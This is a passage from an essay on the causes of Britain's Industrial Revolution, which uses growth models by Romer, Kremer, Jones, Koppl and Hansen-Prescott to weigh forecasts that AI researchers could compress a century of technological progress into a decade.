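# The Industrial Revolution, growth models and whether more labour and ideas are enough for a century of progress in a decade

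## Britain's growth after 1750 and the claim about AI

The Industrial Revolution is the change in British production between about 1760 and 1850, after which income per person kept rising. It began in a few trades, especially cotton, and spread to other countries later in the nineteenth century. Economists and historians still disagree about what caused it. The question now has practical importance because some AI researchers and company leaders expect AI systems to do the work of millions of scientists and engineers. If they do, technology might advance ten times as fast, provided that the number of researchers, human or AI, determines the rate of progress. But Britain's faster growth may also have depended on things that extra researchers would not provide, such as nearby coal, laws that let inventors keep what they earned, or a public that expected methods to improve.

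### How fast Britain grew

Nobody measured national income in medieval England, so historians estimate it from records kept by stewards, clerks and tax collectors. The fullest reconstruction uses manorial accounts up to 1492, then inventories of dead farmers' estates, then farm account books, along with customs records and other sources. For the gap between 1492 and 1553, historians estimate how much food people would have bought given the wages and prices of the time. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) reports the resulting figures for population, gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) adjusted for inflation, and income per person, which is GDP divided by population.

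| Average growth, percent a year | GDP | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1270s–1700 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| of which 1350s–1400s, after the Black Death | −0.30 | −1.06 | 0.76 |
| of which 1650s–1700 | 0.78 | −0.04 | 0.82 |
| Britain, 1700–1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Britain, 1750s–1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Britain, 1800s–1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 |
| United Kingdom, 1870–1913 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

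Almost all the net growth before 1700 came in two periods. Incomes rose after the plague of 1348, when population fell faster than output, stayed roughly level from about 1400 to 1650, and then rose again for half a century. Average growth is lower if the count stops just before the second rise. The economist Matt Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts growth in income per person at about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652 and 1.02 percent a year from 1850 to 1913. The later figure is a little above Broadberry's for the shorter period from 1870.

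Both rates sound tiny, but compounding makes the gap between them large. At 0.07 percent a year, income grows over a century by a factor of 1.0007^100, or 1.07. People end the century 7 percent richer than their great-great-grandparents, a gain they would hardly notice. At 1 percent a year, the factor is 1.01^100, or 2.7. Income doubles in about 70 years, compared with nearly a thousand at the medieval rate.

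Growth during the Industrial Revolution fell between the two. Income per person rose 0.74 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, slightly more slowly than after the Black Death. Incomes rose after the plague because survivors had more land and tools each, but a country cannot keep getting richer by losing people. By contrast, Britain's incomes rose while its population nearly doubled between the 1800s and the 1850s. The economist Simon Kuznets considered this combination of rising population and rising output per person the mark of modern growth. Broadberry adds that Britain pulled ahead of its neighbours more because its bad years were few and mild than because it grew fast in good years.

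Britain's growth was not fast by present standards. Rinehart (2026) points out in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that total GDP grew 2.3 percent a year in Britain's strongest years. The United States averaged 2.2 percent between 2000 and 2025. Income per person in England rose from around $800 before the Black Death to about $3,000 by the mid-nineteenth century, in 1990 prices, but around a fifth of the population still lived at bare subsistence.

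National averages also hide how few trades changed at first. Britain imported 1,130 tonnes of cotton in 1760 and 119,300 tonnes in 1830, according to IPS Journal's *BrAIve new world*, which works out at about 7 percent growth a year. Iron and engineering changed too, with steam engines driving the new machinery. Industrial output as a whole grew 1.5 percent a year from 1759 to 1801 and 3 percent a year over the next half-century, while output per farm worker grew only 0.1 percent a year after 1801. A trade that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows 7 percent a year adds only 0.14 of a percentage point to national growth. Steam is the standard example. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, recounts the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early were a small fraction of the economy.

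### Production, ideas and land

Theories of the Industrial Revolution share a small stock of concepts. The first is the production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs behind it. Here is a simple one for a farming country, from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, Z is land, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters. If α is one half and A is 1, 100 workers on 100 acres produce 100 units of grain, or one each. Quadrupling the workers to 400 on the same land only doubles the harvest to 200 units, or half a unit each.

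The letter A stands for total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined and economists' usual measure of technology. If a mill uses 10 percent more workers and 10 percent more machines and produces 13 percent more cloth, its productivity has risen by about 3 percent. Economists can't observe A directly, so they take the growth of output, subtract the growth of each input weighted by its share of costs, and call the remainder productivity. The remainder therefore includes measurement errors as well as the effects of inventions, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it "some sort of measure of our ignorance".

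Productivity growth in Britain was small but important. Its timing and the size of the change are disputed. Broadberry estimates that income per person grew 0.34 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s, with productivity contributing 0.31 percentage points. From the 1830s to the 1860s, income per person grew 1.11 percent a year, with productivity contributing only 0.36 points and machinery and schooling much of the rest. Bouscasse and colleagues, who use wages and population instead, find no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. In *The Industrial Revolution*, the economic historian Gregory Clark finds a sharper rise, from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year within about fifty years of 1800.

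Unlike land, labour and machines, ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Two weavers cannot work the same loom at once, but every weaver in England could use John Kay's design for the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. If a design saves each weaver an hour a day, it saves a thousand hours a day with a thousand weavers and a million with a million weavers, for the same effort by the inventor. A larger population therefore gets more out of each idea, and it probably also contains more people who might come up with one.

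Against that stands the Malthusian economy, named after the English economist Thomas Malthus, in which population growth on limited land takes back gains in income per person. If employers pay workers what the last worker adds to output, the production function above gives a wage of

W = (1−α) × A × (Z/L)^α

If better ploughs raise A by 10 percent, with α still one half, wages rise 10 percent at first. Better-fed families then raise more children, but the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker lowers the wage. Once England's population is 21 percent larger (1.1 squared), wages are back where they started.

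England between 1300 and 1630 fits this pattern. Plague halved the population by 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which Bouscasse and colleagues take as a sign that productivity had not changed. They also find that population responded only weakly to income. A doubling of incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its loss. Wages in a Malthusian economy could therefore stay high for generations, so a long run of prosperity is poor evidence that a country has escaped. Manufacturing offered one way out because, as the St. Louis Fed's *Fruit of the Boom* explains, with machines like Kay's, what workers could make no longer depended on the amount of land.

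Two further concepts, institutions and culture, have no symbol of their own in these equations. Institutions are the laws, rules and organisations that set what people gain or lose by their actions. The economist Douglass North called them the rules of the game. Suppose the owner of a spinning machine keeps the profit in one town, but the guild in another town may confiscate the same machine. Building a second machine makes sense only in the first town. Culture means the beliefs and values people share, such as whether they expect and welcome improvement. A millwright who believes that his grandfather's waterwheel cannot be improved will never test another shape, however much the law would let him earn from it.

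### The claim about AI

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the best-known version of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would more likely than not bring as much technological progress in ten years as the recent pace would bring in a hundred. Human research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their productivity, grows about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI research effort multiplies about 25-fold a year, and in their model a 600-fold rise in combined human and AI effort over ten years would be enough. They grant that "institutional and cultural factors matter too", but they hold those factors equal and derive the faster progress from the number of researchers. The history of the Industrial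 Revolution can help settle whether holding those factors equal is fair.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had made a narrower forecast in October 2024. He imagined millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and guessed that they would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 (Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*). His main evidence is that biology owes much of its progress to a few discoveries that skilled people could have made sooner. Scientists had known of CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, since the 1980s, but took some 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He also lists limits on how much intelligence can speed up progress, including the rate at which cells grow, missing data, and laws on clinical trials.

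On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a four-sentence statement organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Axios reported that within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. The breadth of the list shows that the idea has become respectable, but it is weaker evidence that the transformation will happen, because the signatories wrote only "may" and "could" and gave no growth rate. Korinek worried that societies, which had decades to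 adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

### Inventions, productivity and GDP

People who discuss these forecasts often conflate more inventions, faster productivity growth and faster GDP growth. An invention exists once someone has a method that works. Productivity rises when enough firms, in a large enough part of the economy, use the method to get more output from the same inputs. GDP can grow because productivity rises or because there are more workers and machines. In Britain, for example, population growth accounted for well over half of the 2.08 percent annual GDP growth between the 1800s and the 1850s.

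A thought experiment on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) shows that a huge technical advance can add little to GDP. Software spending is about 2 percent of the American economy. If AI achieved the staggering technical feat of bringing the price of all software to zero, buyers who kept using the same programs would have that 2 percent of GDP to spend on something else. They would also gain from using more software, but the country would have no more land or natural resources than before. Land and natural resources are bottlenecks here, meaning inputs that others cannot replace and whose scarcity limits total output.

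Even a century of progress in a decade would raise GDP less than it may seem to. If productivity normally grows 1 percent a year, it multiplies by 2.7 in a hundred years. To make the same gain in ten years, it would have to grow about 10.5 percent a year, and that assumes every invention reaches every user at once. Explosive growth, meaning growth of world output far beyond any past rate, usually refers to something faster. Open Philanthropy defines it as 30 percent a year, at which output doubles every two to three years. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish the two in the Forethought paper. They expect a technology explosion from AI research, and an industrial explosion once robots can build factories and more robots with little human labour.

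Amodei made a similar distinction in 2024, when he was more confident that AI could invent technologies than that it could deliver economic growth. He called growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries a "dream scenario". By 2026 he was speaking of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the economists Moll and Imas (2026) in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies within 10 to 15 years, and their baseline is 4 to 5 percent. Anthropic's own scenarios range from 2.4 percent to an "extreme" 15.4 percent, with 5.4 percent in between, and the economist Diane Coyle objects that studies of this kind focus on what AI can supply and seldom address what people will want the extra output for (Bennett School of Public Policy,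 *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, 2026). These doubts about GDP don't count directly against the forecast of a century of inventions in a decade, which depends on what makes research productive.

### Four accounts of the acceleration

Historical accounts disagree about why Britain's growth sped up. Some economists think more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people, until growth that had been too slow to notice became fast. Others hold that Britain first had to overcome the limits of scarce land through coal, machines and, in some versions, schooling. North and his followers argue that political and legal institutions mattered most, because people invent and invest when they expect to keep the proceeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives most weight to culture, especially among the scientists, engineers and craftsmen who believed in improvement and shared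 "useful knowledge", his term for knowledge of nature and techniques that people can apply in production.

The accounts can overlap. Robert Allen, one of those who stress coal, argues that British inventors built labour-saving, coal-burning machines because British labour was expensive and coal was cheap. Allen and Mokyr regard each other as rivals, but Crafts thought both could be right, and Broadberry agrees, since inventors may have been responding to British prices in a society shaped by the Enlightenment.

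## The view that more people produce more ideas, and ideas more people

The simplest account of Britain's acceleration is that more people produce more ideas and ideas support more people, so each round of growth is a little faster than the one before. On this view, the Industrial Revolution was the point at which a very old process became fast enough to see, not the result of a special British cause.

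### Romer on ideas that everyone can use

The argument depends on ideas being nonrival. Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrated the consequences with a company that makes disk drives. Its engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the company builds a second factory and hires another 100 workers, but nobody has to design the drive again. If the engineers had instead spent 20,000 hours designing a 30-megabyte drive, two factories would produce three times the original storage, although the company would have only doubled each input.

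Let A be the stock of ideas, X the factories, workers and materials, and F the production function. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling A as well more than doubles output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2019) explains the effect on living standards in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize. A country with twice as many workers needs twice as many computers to keep the same number per worker, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head, and a country can raise the total by having more people look for them.

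Romer also needed an idea production function, which is an equation giving the rate of new ideas from research effort and the stock of existing ideas. His is

new ideas per year = δ × H × A

H is the human capital of the researchers, measured by their education and training, and δ is their productivity. A appears on the right because an engineer today can draw on everything earlier engineers worked out. If H stays the same, the stock of ideas grows at a constant rate, δH, and doubling H doubles that rate.

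Romer supplied the foundation for the view that people and ideas suffice, but he did not hold it himself. In his model, H measures skill, not the number of people. He concluded that "having a large population is not sufficient to generate growth", which he gave as one reason why China and India could not treat their huge home markets as a substitute for trade. If a country has too little human capital, nobody in the model does research, because every skilled person is worth more producing goods for immediate use. Romer also assumed that inventors work partly for profit, so the law or secrecy must keep at least some imitators from using a design that anyone could copy. As evidence that inventors respond to the size of the market, he cites Kenneth Sokoloff's finding that patenting in early nineteenth-century America rose sharply in counties that gained a canal or a navigable river.

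### Kremer's loop between people and technology

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made the bolder assumption that the number of people is what counts. His model starts from the farming economy described earlier, with technology A, land Z, labour L and a number α for the importance of land. Everyone works, so L is also the population, and output per person is

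y = A × (Z/L)^α

Population rises when y is above a subsistence level, ȳ, and falls when y is below it. Kremer first supposes that this happens at once, so that income is always at subsistence. Setting y equal to ȳ and solving for L gives the population that the land can support:

L = Z × (A/ȳ)^(1/α)

If α is one third, technology that is 10 percent better supports 1.1³ times as many people, or 33 percent more. For small changes, population grows 1/α times as fast as technology.

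Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use them all. The growth rate of technology is therefore g × L, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of population = (g/α) × L

Here the growth rate is proportional to the population, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it stays constant. Suppose a world begins with 5 million people and a growth rate of 0.01 percent a year. The equation then produces the following history.

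| Year | Population (millions) | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 7,500 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 8,750 | 40 | 0.08 |
| 9,375 | 80 | 0.16 |
| 9,688 | 160 | 0.32 |
| 9,844 | 320 | 0.64 |
| 9,922 | 640 | 1.28 |
| 9,961 | 1,280 | 2.56 |

The first doubling takes 5,000 years and the last takes 39. Someone born in the year 9,900, when the population is 500 million, would see it reach 1,280 million by the age of 61. Nothing special happened around the year 9,800, though a historian of this world might well look for a change then. People are exactly as inventive at the end as at the beginning, and with α at one third, technology has improved only 6.3-fold in the whole period.

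If the pattern in the table continued, population would become infinite in the year 10,000. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger, so the fitted curve reaches infinity at a finite date. The pattern must break down before then. In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, presumably in jest, gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade of their article.

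The table also keeps income per person at subsistence throughout, so it leaves out the rise in incomes that most needs explaining about Britain. Kremer gets incomes to rise by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. With 1,280 million people, technology improves about 0.85 percent a year, and population would have to grow 2.56 percent a year to cancel the whole gain. If population can grow only 1.5 percent a year, crowding on the land offsets 0.5 percentage points of the gain, and income per person grows by the remaining 0.35 percent. Population and income then rise together, as they did in Britain after 1800. Kremer adds that people have fewer children once they are rich enough, which slows population growth and lets more of each improvement go to raising incomes.

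To test the model, Kremer assembled estimates of world population going back a million years. He put the population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 545 million in 1600 and 5.3 billion in 1990. It grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Growth reached 2 percent in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, growth was about half a percentage point faster for each additional billion people. Population alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when Kremer gave long periods more weight.

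The ancient figures rest on archaeology and much guesswork. Kremer replies that growth before farming was certainly tiny, so even a large proportional error barely changes the result. That is a fair defence of the broad pattern, but it doesn't show that growth sped up smoothly. David Roodman and Ben Garfinkel have since examined that question with more careful statistics. When Kremer ended his own series at 1960, before falling birth rates slowed growth, he found signs of a break around 1800. He thought social or economic conditions might have made people more inventive, or that a group of related inventions might have arrived together.

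### Regions that the rising seas separated

Technology and population both rose worldwide over time, which almost any theory of progress can explain. Kremer's better evidence comes from places that lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges that had linked Eurasia and Africa with the Americas, and Australia with Tasmania. If every region began with similar tools and the same number of people per square kilometre, the largest region had the most potential inventors. It should therefore have been the most advanced and the most densely populated by 1500, when European ships restored contact.

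Kremer compared the actual densities with his model's predictions. He started each region at 0.031 people per square kilometre and chose the strength of the loop between population and ideas to match Eurasia and Africa, so only the other three rows test the model's predictions.

| Region | Land, million km² | Population around 1500, millions | People per km² | Predicted people per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
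| Eurasia and Africa | 83.98 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| The Americas | 38.43 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The people of Flinders Island, about 680 square kilometres in area, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population had no influence on technology, the four inhabited regions' ranking by technology would match their ranking by size only once in 24 times, or once in 120 with Flinders Island included.

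Britain itself fell behind by this measure after the sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC. Immigrants had to bring it farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

The predictions for Australia and Tasmania are close, and the model explains why their densities were similar although Australia is more than a hundred times larger. In both places the population was too small for the loop to start. But the prediction for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. Matching Eurasia and Africa also requires a much stronger loop than matching world history does, at 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people instead of about half a point. Kremer can raise the American prediction to 0.2 by assuming more people in 10,000 BC and counting sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. Both changes are reasonable, but he proposed them after seeing the misfit.

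A more serious difficulty is that the regions differed in more than size. Eurasia had wheat, rice, cattle and horses, while more than half of Australia is desert. The odds of 1 in 24 hold only if land area is unrelated to anything else that helps technology, and a large continent is likely to have more useful plants and animals as well as more inventors. With four regions, no statistical method can tell these explanations apart. The comparison makes it hard to believe that population was irrelevant, but it can't show that population was enough.

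### Jones and the share of output that goes to inventors

Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, put the same loop into a fuller model and asked how much of history it could reproduce. Output again comes from ideas, labour and land, but people now divide their working time between producing goods and producing ideas. If R is the number of people looking for ideas, then

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

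The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice as many ideas, because some of them find the same thing. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search. A positive φ means that old ideas help people find new ones, and a negative φ means that people have already made the easy discoveries. Romer's equation has φ equal to 1, whereas Jones requires it to be smaller. Dividing both sides by A shows why this matters:

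growth rate of ideas = δ × R^λ / A^(1−φ)

As A rises, the right-hand side shrinks unless R rises too. Models with this property are called semi-endogenous growth models. In these models, ideas get harder to find, as recent evidence suggests they do, so steady growth needs ever more research effort.

Technology must also improve fast enough to offset the shortage of land. If λ is 1, φ is one half and output rises in proportion to ideas, population growth of 1 percent a year eventually makes ideas grow by 2 percent a year. If α is one third, crowding reduces growth by a third of a percentage point, so income per person grows by about 1.7 percent a year. If φ were low enough or land important enough, crowding would outweigh the growth in ideas and incomes would never take off.

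In the model, living standards affect population through births and deaths. People choose how much time to spend working and how much raising children, and fewer die as consumption rises. When wages are very low, an increase lets families afford more children, but at high wages parents lose more pay by taking time away from work, so they choose to have fewer. The model can therefore produce thousands of years of near-stagnation, followed by a surge in population and then a fall in birth rates.

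Unlike Kremer's simple model, Jones's gives a share of output, π, to inventors and the rest to people who produce goods. He reads π as a measure of institutions, including patents, prizes, royal patronage and the general security of property. Each group divides its share equally among its members, and people move between the two occupations until the pay is equal. In equilibrium, the share of workers looking for ideas is therefore π. A society of 10 million workers that pays inventors 1 percent of output has 100,000 people looking for ideas. At 0.1 percent, it would need 100 million workers to have as many.

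The simulation runs from 25,000 BC to the twentieth century. In the working-paper version, Jones (1999) finds that the number of new ideas a year rises about 110,000-fold and divides the increase into three factors. The larger population multiplies new ideas by 108, help from earlier discoveries by 4, and the higher share for inventors by 245. In logarithms, which give each doubling equal weight, the inventors' share accounts for 48 percent of the rise and population for 40 percent. Jones calls this share the single most important factor in the transition to modern growth in the working paper, but softens that to "arguably" in the published article.

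He then ran the simulation without the large twentieth-century increase in π. The industrial revolution still came, but more than 300 years later. By "industrial revolution" Jones means the whole worldwide rise in living standards that culminated in the twentieth century, so the result does not show how Britain would have fared in 1800 under worse laws. It still lends considerable support to the institutional view. Population and ideas make growth inevitable in the model, at least for a range of parameter values. A delay of 300 years is short compared with 25,000 years of history, but it means that institutions largely determine the century in which incomes rise.

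The importance of this concession depends on what π measures. Jones chose the changes in π, along with temporary shocks such as war and famine, to make the simulation match the population data exactly. He did not derive them from records of what medieval or Victorian inventors earned. The factor of 245 is therefore partly a remainder, like productivity. Better schools, scientific societies or a stronger belief in improvement would also have drawn more people into the search for ideas, and all of these would have appeared in the simulation as a higher π.

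Historians have criticised the property-rights reading. Broadberry (2007), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Very Long Run Growth*, complains that institutions remain a "black box" in the model, changing for no stated reason. He also writes that the industrial revolution does not occur without the change, whereas Jones found only a delay. Luis Angeles (2011), in *Institutions, Property Rights, and Economic Development in Historical Perspective*, reviewed what economic historians know about property rights, investment and new ideas, and concluded that the evidence does not support property rights as the explanation of the Industrial Revolution. If Angeles is right, Jones is correct that something besides population was needed but has probably misidentified it.

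The meaning of π also matters for the claim about AI. In Jones's equations, paying inventors more affects ideas only by raising R. Millions of AI researchers would raise R directly, with no change in the law, and could do what centuries of better institutions did. But if the missing factor of 245 includes conditions that made each researcher more effective, adding researchers would leave those conditions unchanged.

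### Sudden takeoff from combining old tools

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) leaves out both inventors' pay and research as a separate occupation. It treats invention as tinkering, in which somebody modifies an existing good or combines a few, as the Wright brothers' generation did by putting an internal combustion engine on a glider. Most attempts fail, but each success becomes a part that later tinkerers can use.

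Let M be the number of different goods and C(M, i) the number of ways to choose i of them. The number of new goods in each period is

P × [a₁C(M, 1) + a₂C(M, 2) + a₃C(M, 3) + a₄C(M, 4)]

P sets the general chance of success, and the numbers a₁ to a₄ get smaller because larger combinations are less likely to work. Growth speeds up because the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of goods. People with 50 goods can choose four of them in 230,300 ways. With 100 goods, they can do so in 3,921,225 ways, 17 times as many. Even if P stays the same, the stock of tools therefore grows extremely slowly when it is small and explosively when it is larger. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) derives the same growth pattern from a related model. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows that the equation produces a hyperbolic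 curve when time is continuous instead of divided into steps.

Koppl and his co-authors conclude that takeoff was certain to happen eventually and that its arrival in England was largely an accident. They consider rulers who seize what others make, and retell the Roman story of a craftsman who showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass. The emperor feared for the value of his gold and had him killed. In the model, such behaviour only lowers P, and even a very low P eventually leads to takeoff.

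Even if growth is certain to speed up eventually, the wait can be long. The number of new goods is proportional to P, so the wait is roughly proportional to 1/P. If takeoff would have taken 10,000 years, a P that is 10 percent lower adds about 1,100 years. Two societies with slightly different laws could take off a thousand years apart, so historians of institutions still have much to explain, including why growth sped up around 1800.

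Even in theory, the explosion is certain only if people never lose more techniques than they gain. Koppl and colleagues count only the net increase in goods. *The TAP equation* (2022) studies a later version of the model, named after the "theory of the adjacent possible", which includes a rate at which existing goods disappear. When M is small, losses can exceed new combinations, and the stock of goods then shrinks instead of exploding. Kremer had noted a similar loss in Tasmania, where people lost the ability to make bone tools that their ancestors had used. Some variants in which goods become obsolete with age also avoid the explosion when M is large.

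Unlike the other models, the combinatorial model does not include the number of people in its equation for new goods. Koppl and colleagues take population from historical estimates and use it only to calculate output, so a thousand tinkerers and a billion tinkerers with the same tools would invent equally fast unless P changed. The model gives a reason why ideas might lead to more ideas, but it does not support the claim that more researchers speed up invention. Its good fit to world output since the year 1 is weak evidence for the model, because Koppl and colleagues chose its parameters to produce that fit.

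### Equal inventiveness and the free spread of ideas

Kremer's result requires the average person to be equally inventive in every period. The popular essay *Was the Industrial Revolution inevitable?* objects that few people in a farming society could invent much, since about 3 percent lived in cities and at most a third of those had the relevant skills. The essay wrongly describes Jones's model as one of recombination, but its objection applies to any model that assumes inventors are a fixed share of the population. On the essay's figures, a farming country of 100 million has about a million potential inventors, as many as a country of 10 million where 30 percent of people live in cities. Farmers did improve farming, so the essay probably overstates the contrast, but it is right that the number of inventors need not rise with population.

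More people on the same land are poorer, and poorer people may invent less. Kremer allows for this by letting research productivity rise with income. With α at one third, income per person falls with the cube root of population. Extra people would then reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. That is a demanding condition, so the objection that poverty stifles invention does not break the loop. The loop would break if the laws or beliefs that make people inventive got worse as population grew, but Kremer assumes that these are unrelated to population.

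The models also depend on ideas spreading. Romer assumes that every researcher has free access to all existing knowledge. Kremer assumes less, allowing ideas to take any length of time to spread, and he uses this to explain why Belgium is rich and the far more populous Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) is not. Most of what Belgians use was invented elsewhere, but they had the skills and institutions to adopt it. This explanation is sensible, and it means that institutions help spread ideas even where they played no part in producing them.

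The models do not explain why Britain, with only about 1 percent of the world's people in 1800, industrialised first, whether ideas spread quickly or slowly. If ideas spread quickly, inventors everywhere could build on the same ideas, and growth should have sped up in many places at once. If ideas spread slowly, the most populous societies should have led, yet, as Broadberry points out, China's population roughly tripled between 1685 and 1790 without an industrial revolution. Britain's lead must have had some cause other than the number of people.

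Defenders can answer that they are explaining the world's history, and that somewhere had to be first. This is the most defensible form of the theory, and the long rise in population growth supports it. But Kremer limits it to very long periods, over which differences in research productivity may average out. Over shorter periods, and between countries, he thinks those differences often matter more than population. Ninety years in one country and a decade of AI research are both short periods by his standards.

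## The view that coal, machines and schooling freed growth from land

Population growth can cancel the benefit of new ideas if more people have to share the same land. Several economists and historians therefore think the decisive change in Britain was that production came to depend less on land. Coal replaced woodland as the source of heat, factories needed little land, and parents later had fewer children and schooled them better. Each of these changes would let new ideas raise incomes instead of population, but it is harder to show that any of them would produce the ideas.

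### How land holds income back

In the farming economy described earlier, income per person is A × (Z/L)^α, where A is productivity, Z is land, L is labour and α is land's share of output. If the amount of land never changes, then

growth of income per person = growth of productivity − α × growth of population

Suppose productivity grows 0.5 percent a year and population 1.3 percent, close to what Bouscasse and colleagues and Broadberry estimate for Britain in the early nineteenth century.

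| Land's share of output | Growth lost to crowding, points a year | Growth of income per person, percent a year | Gain in income over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.39 | 0.11 | 12 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.07 | 0.44 | 54 percent |

Inventors are equally productive in both rows and families have equally many children. Only the importance of land differs.

By the same formula, an escape from land can explain only part of Britain's growth. Cutting land's share from 30 to 5 percent adds about 0.33 percentage points a year to growth, whereas British income per person grew 1.11 percent a year between the 1830s and the 1860s. Without productivity growth, incomes would still fall, but more slowly. A country that depends less on land keeps more of its gains, but it still needs inventions or investment to make them.

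### Farms and factories

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, whose final version appeared in 2002, explain why land's share fell without assuming that people or laws changed. Their model has two ways to produce the same good. With K for capital, meaning machines and buildings, these are

farm output = A × K^0.1 × L^0.6 × Z^0.3

factory output = B × K^0.4 × L^0.6

In this model, land's share of output is 30 percent in farming and zero in factories. Factories replace land, much as AI might one day replace human labour.

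Nobody builds a factory that would lose money. If w is the wage and r is the rent on a unit of capital, both measured in units of the good, a factory makes a profit only when

B > (r/0.4)^0.4 × (w/0.6)^0.6

The right-hand side is the lowest cost of making one unit in a factory whose productivity is 1. Suppose that cost is 8 units of output. A factory with a productivity of 4 spends 2 units on labour and capital for every unit it makes, so its owner soon closes it. At a productivity of 8, the owner breaks even.

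Population growth ensures that the switch eventually happens. While everybody farms, the population grows with each improvement, so the wage and the rent on capital stay the same. The right-hand side therefore stays at 8 while B rises. If B starts at 1 and grows 1.2 percent a year, the first factory opens after about 175 years. At 0.1 percent a year, it opens after about 2,080 years. This is why Hansen and Prescott call the transition "inevitable". Once it begins, workers move from farms to factories, where a larger workforce does not mean less land for each worker. In their simulation, farms employ less than 1 percent of labour and capital within three generations.

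The model fits the broad facts. English builders earned the same real wage in 1264 as they did on average between 1750 and 1800, and rents rose and fell with population in between. American farmland was worth 88 percent of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9 percent in 1990. But Hansen and Prescott chose the model's numbers to match England before 1800 and rich countries after the Second World War, so it was bound to fit those two periods. The fall in the value of land is better evidence, because they did not fit the model to it.

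The weakest part is B, the productivity of factories. Hansen and Prescott take its growth rate, about 1.2 percent a year, from the post-war economy and apply it to every period. Factory methods in their simulation therefore improve as fast in the 175 years before anyone uses them as they do in the twentieth century. Real machines improved largely because people built them, ran them and found faults. Kremer's loop between population and ideas could account for the early improvements, but then people and ideas would explain the growth, and factories would be a result. Hansen and Prescott suggest that institutions and policies may explain why England industrialised before China. They also assume, without explaining why, that births fall once people are rich.

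### Smaller families and more schooling

Galor and Weil (1998), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, which reached its published form in 2000, make the fall in births part of the explanation. Parents in their model decide how many children to have and how much to educate each one. They face a trade-off:

number of children × (time to raise one + time to school one) = time set aside for children

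If a couple can spare 20 percent of their time for children, and each child takes 5 percent to raise and another 5 percent to school, they can have four unschooled children or two schooled ones.

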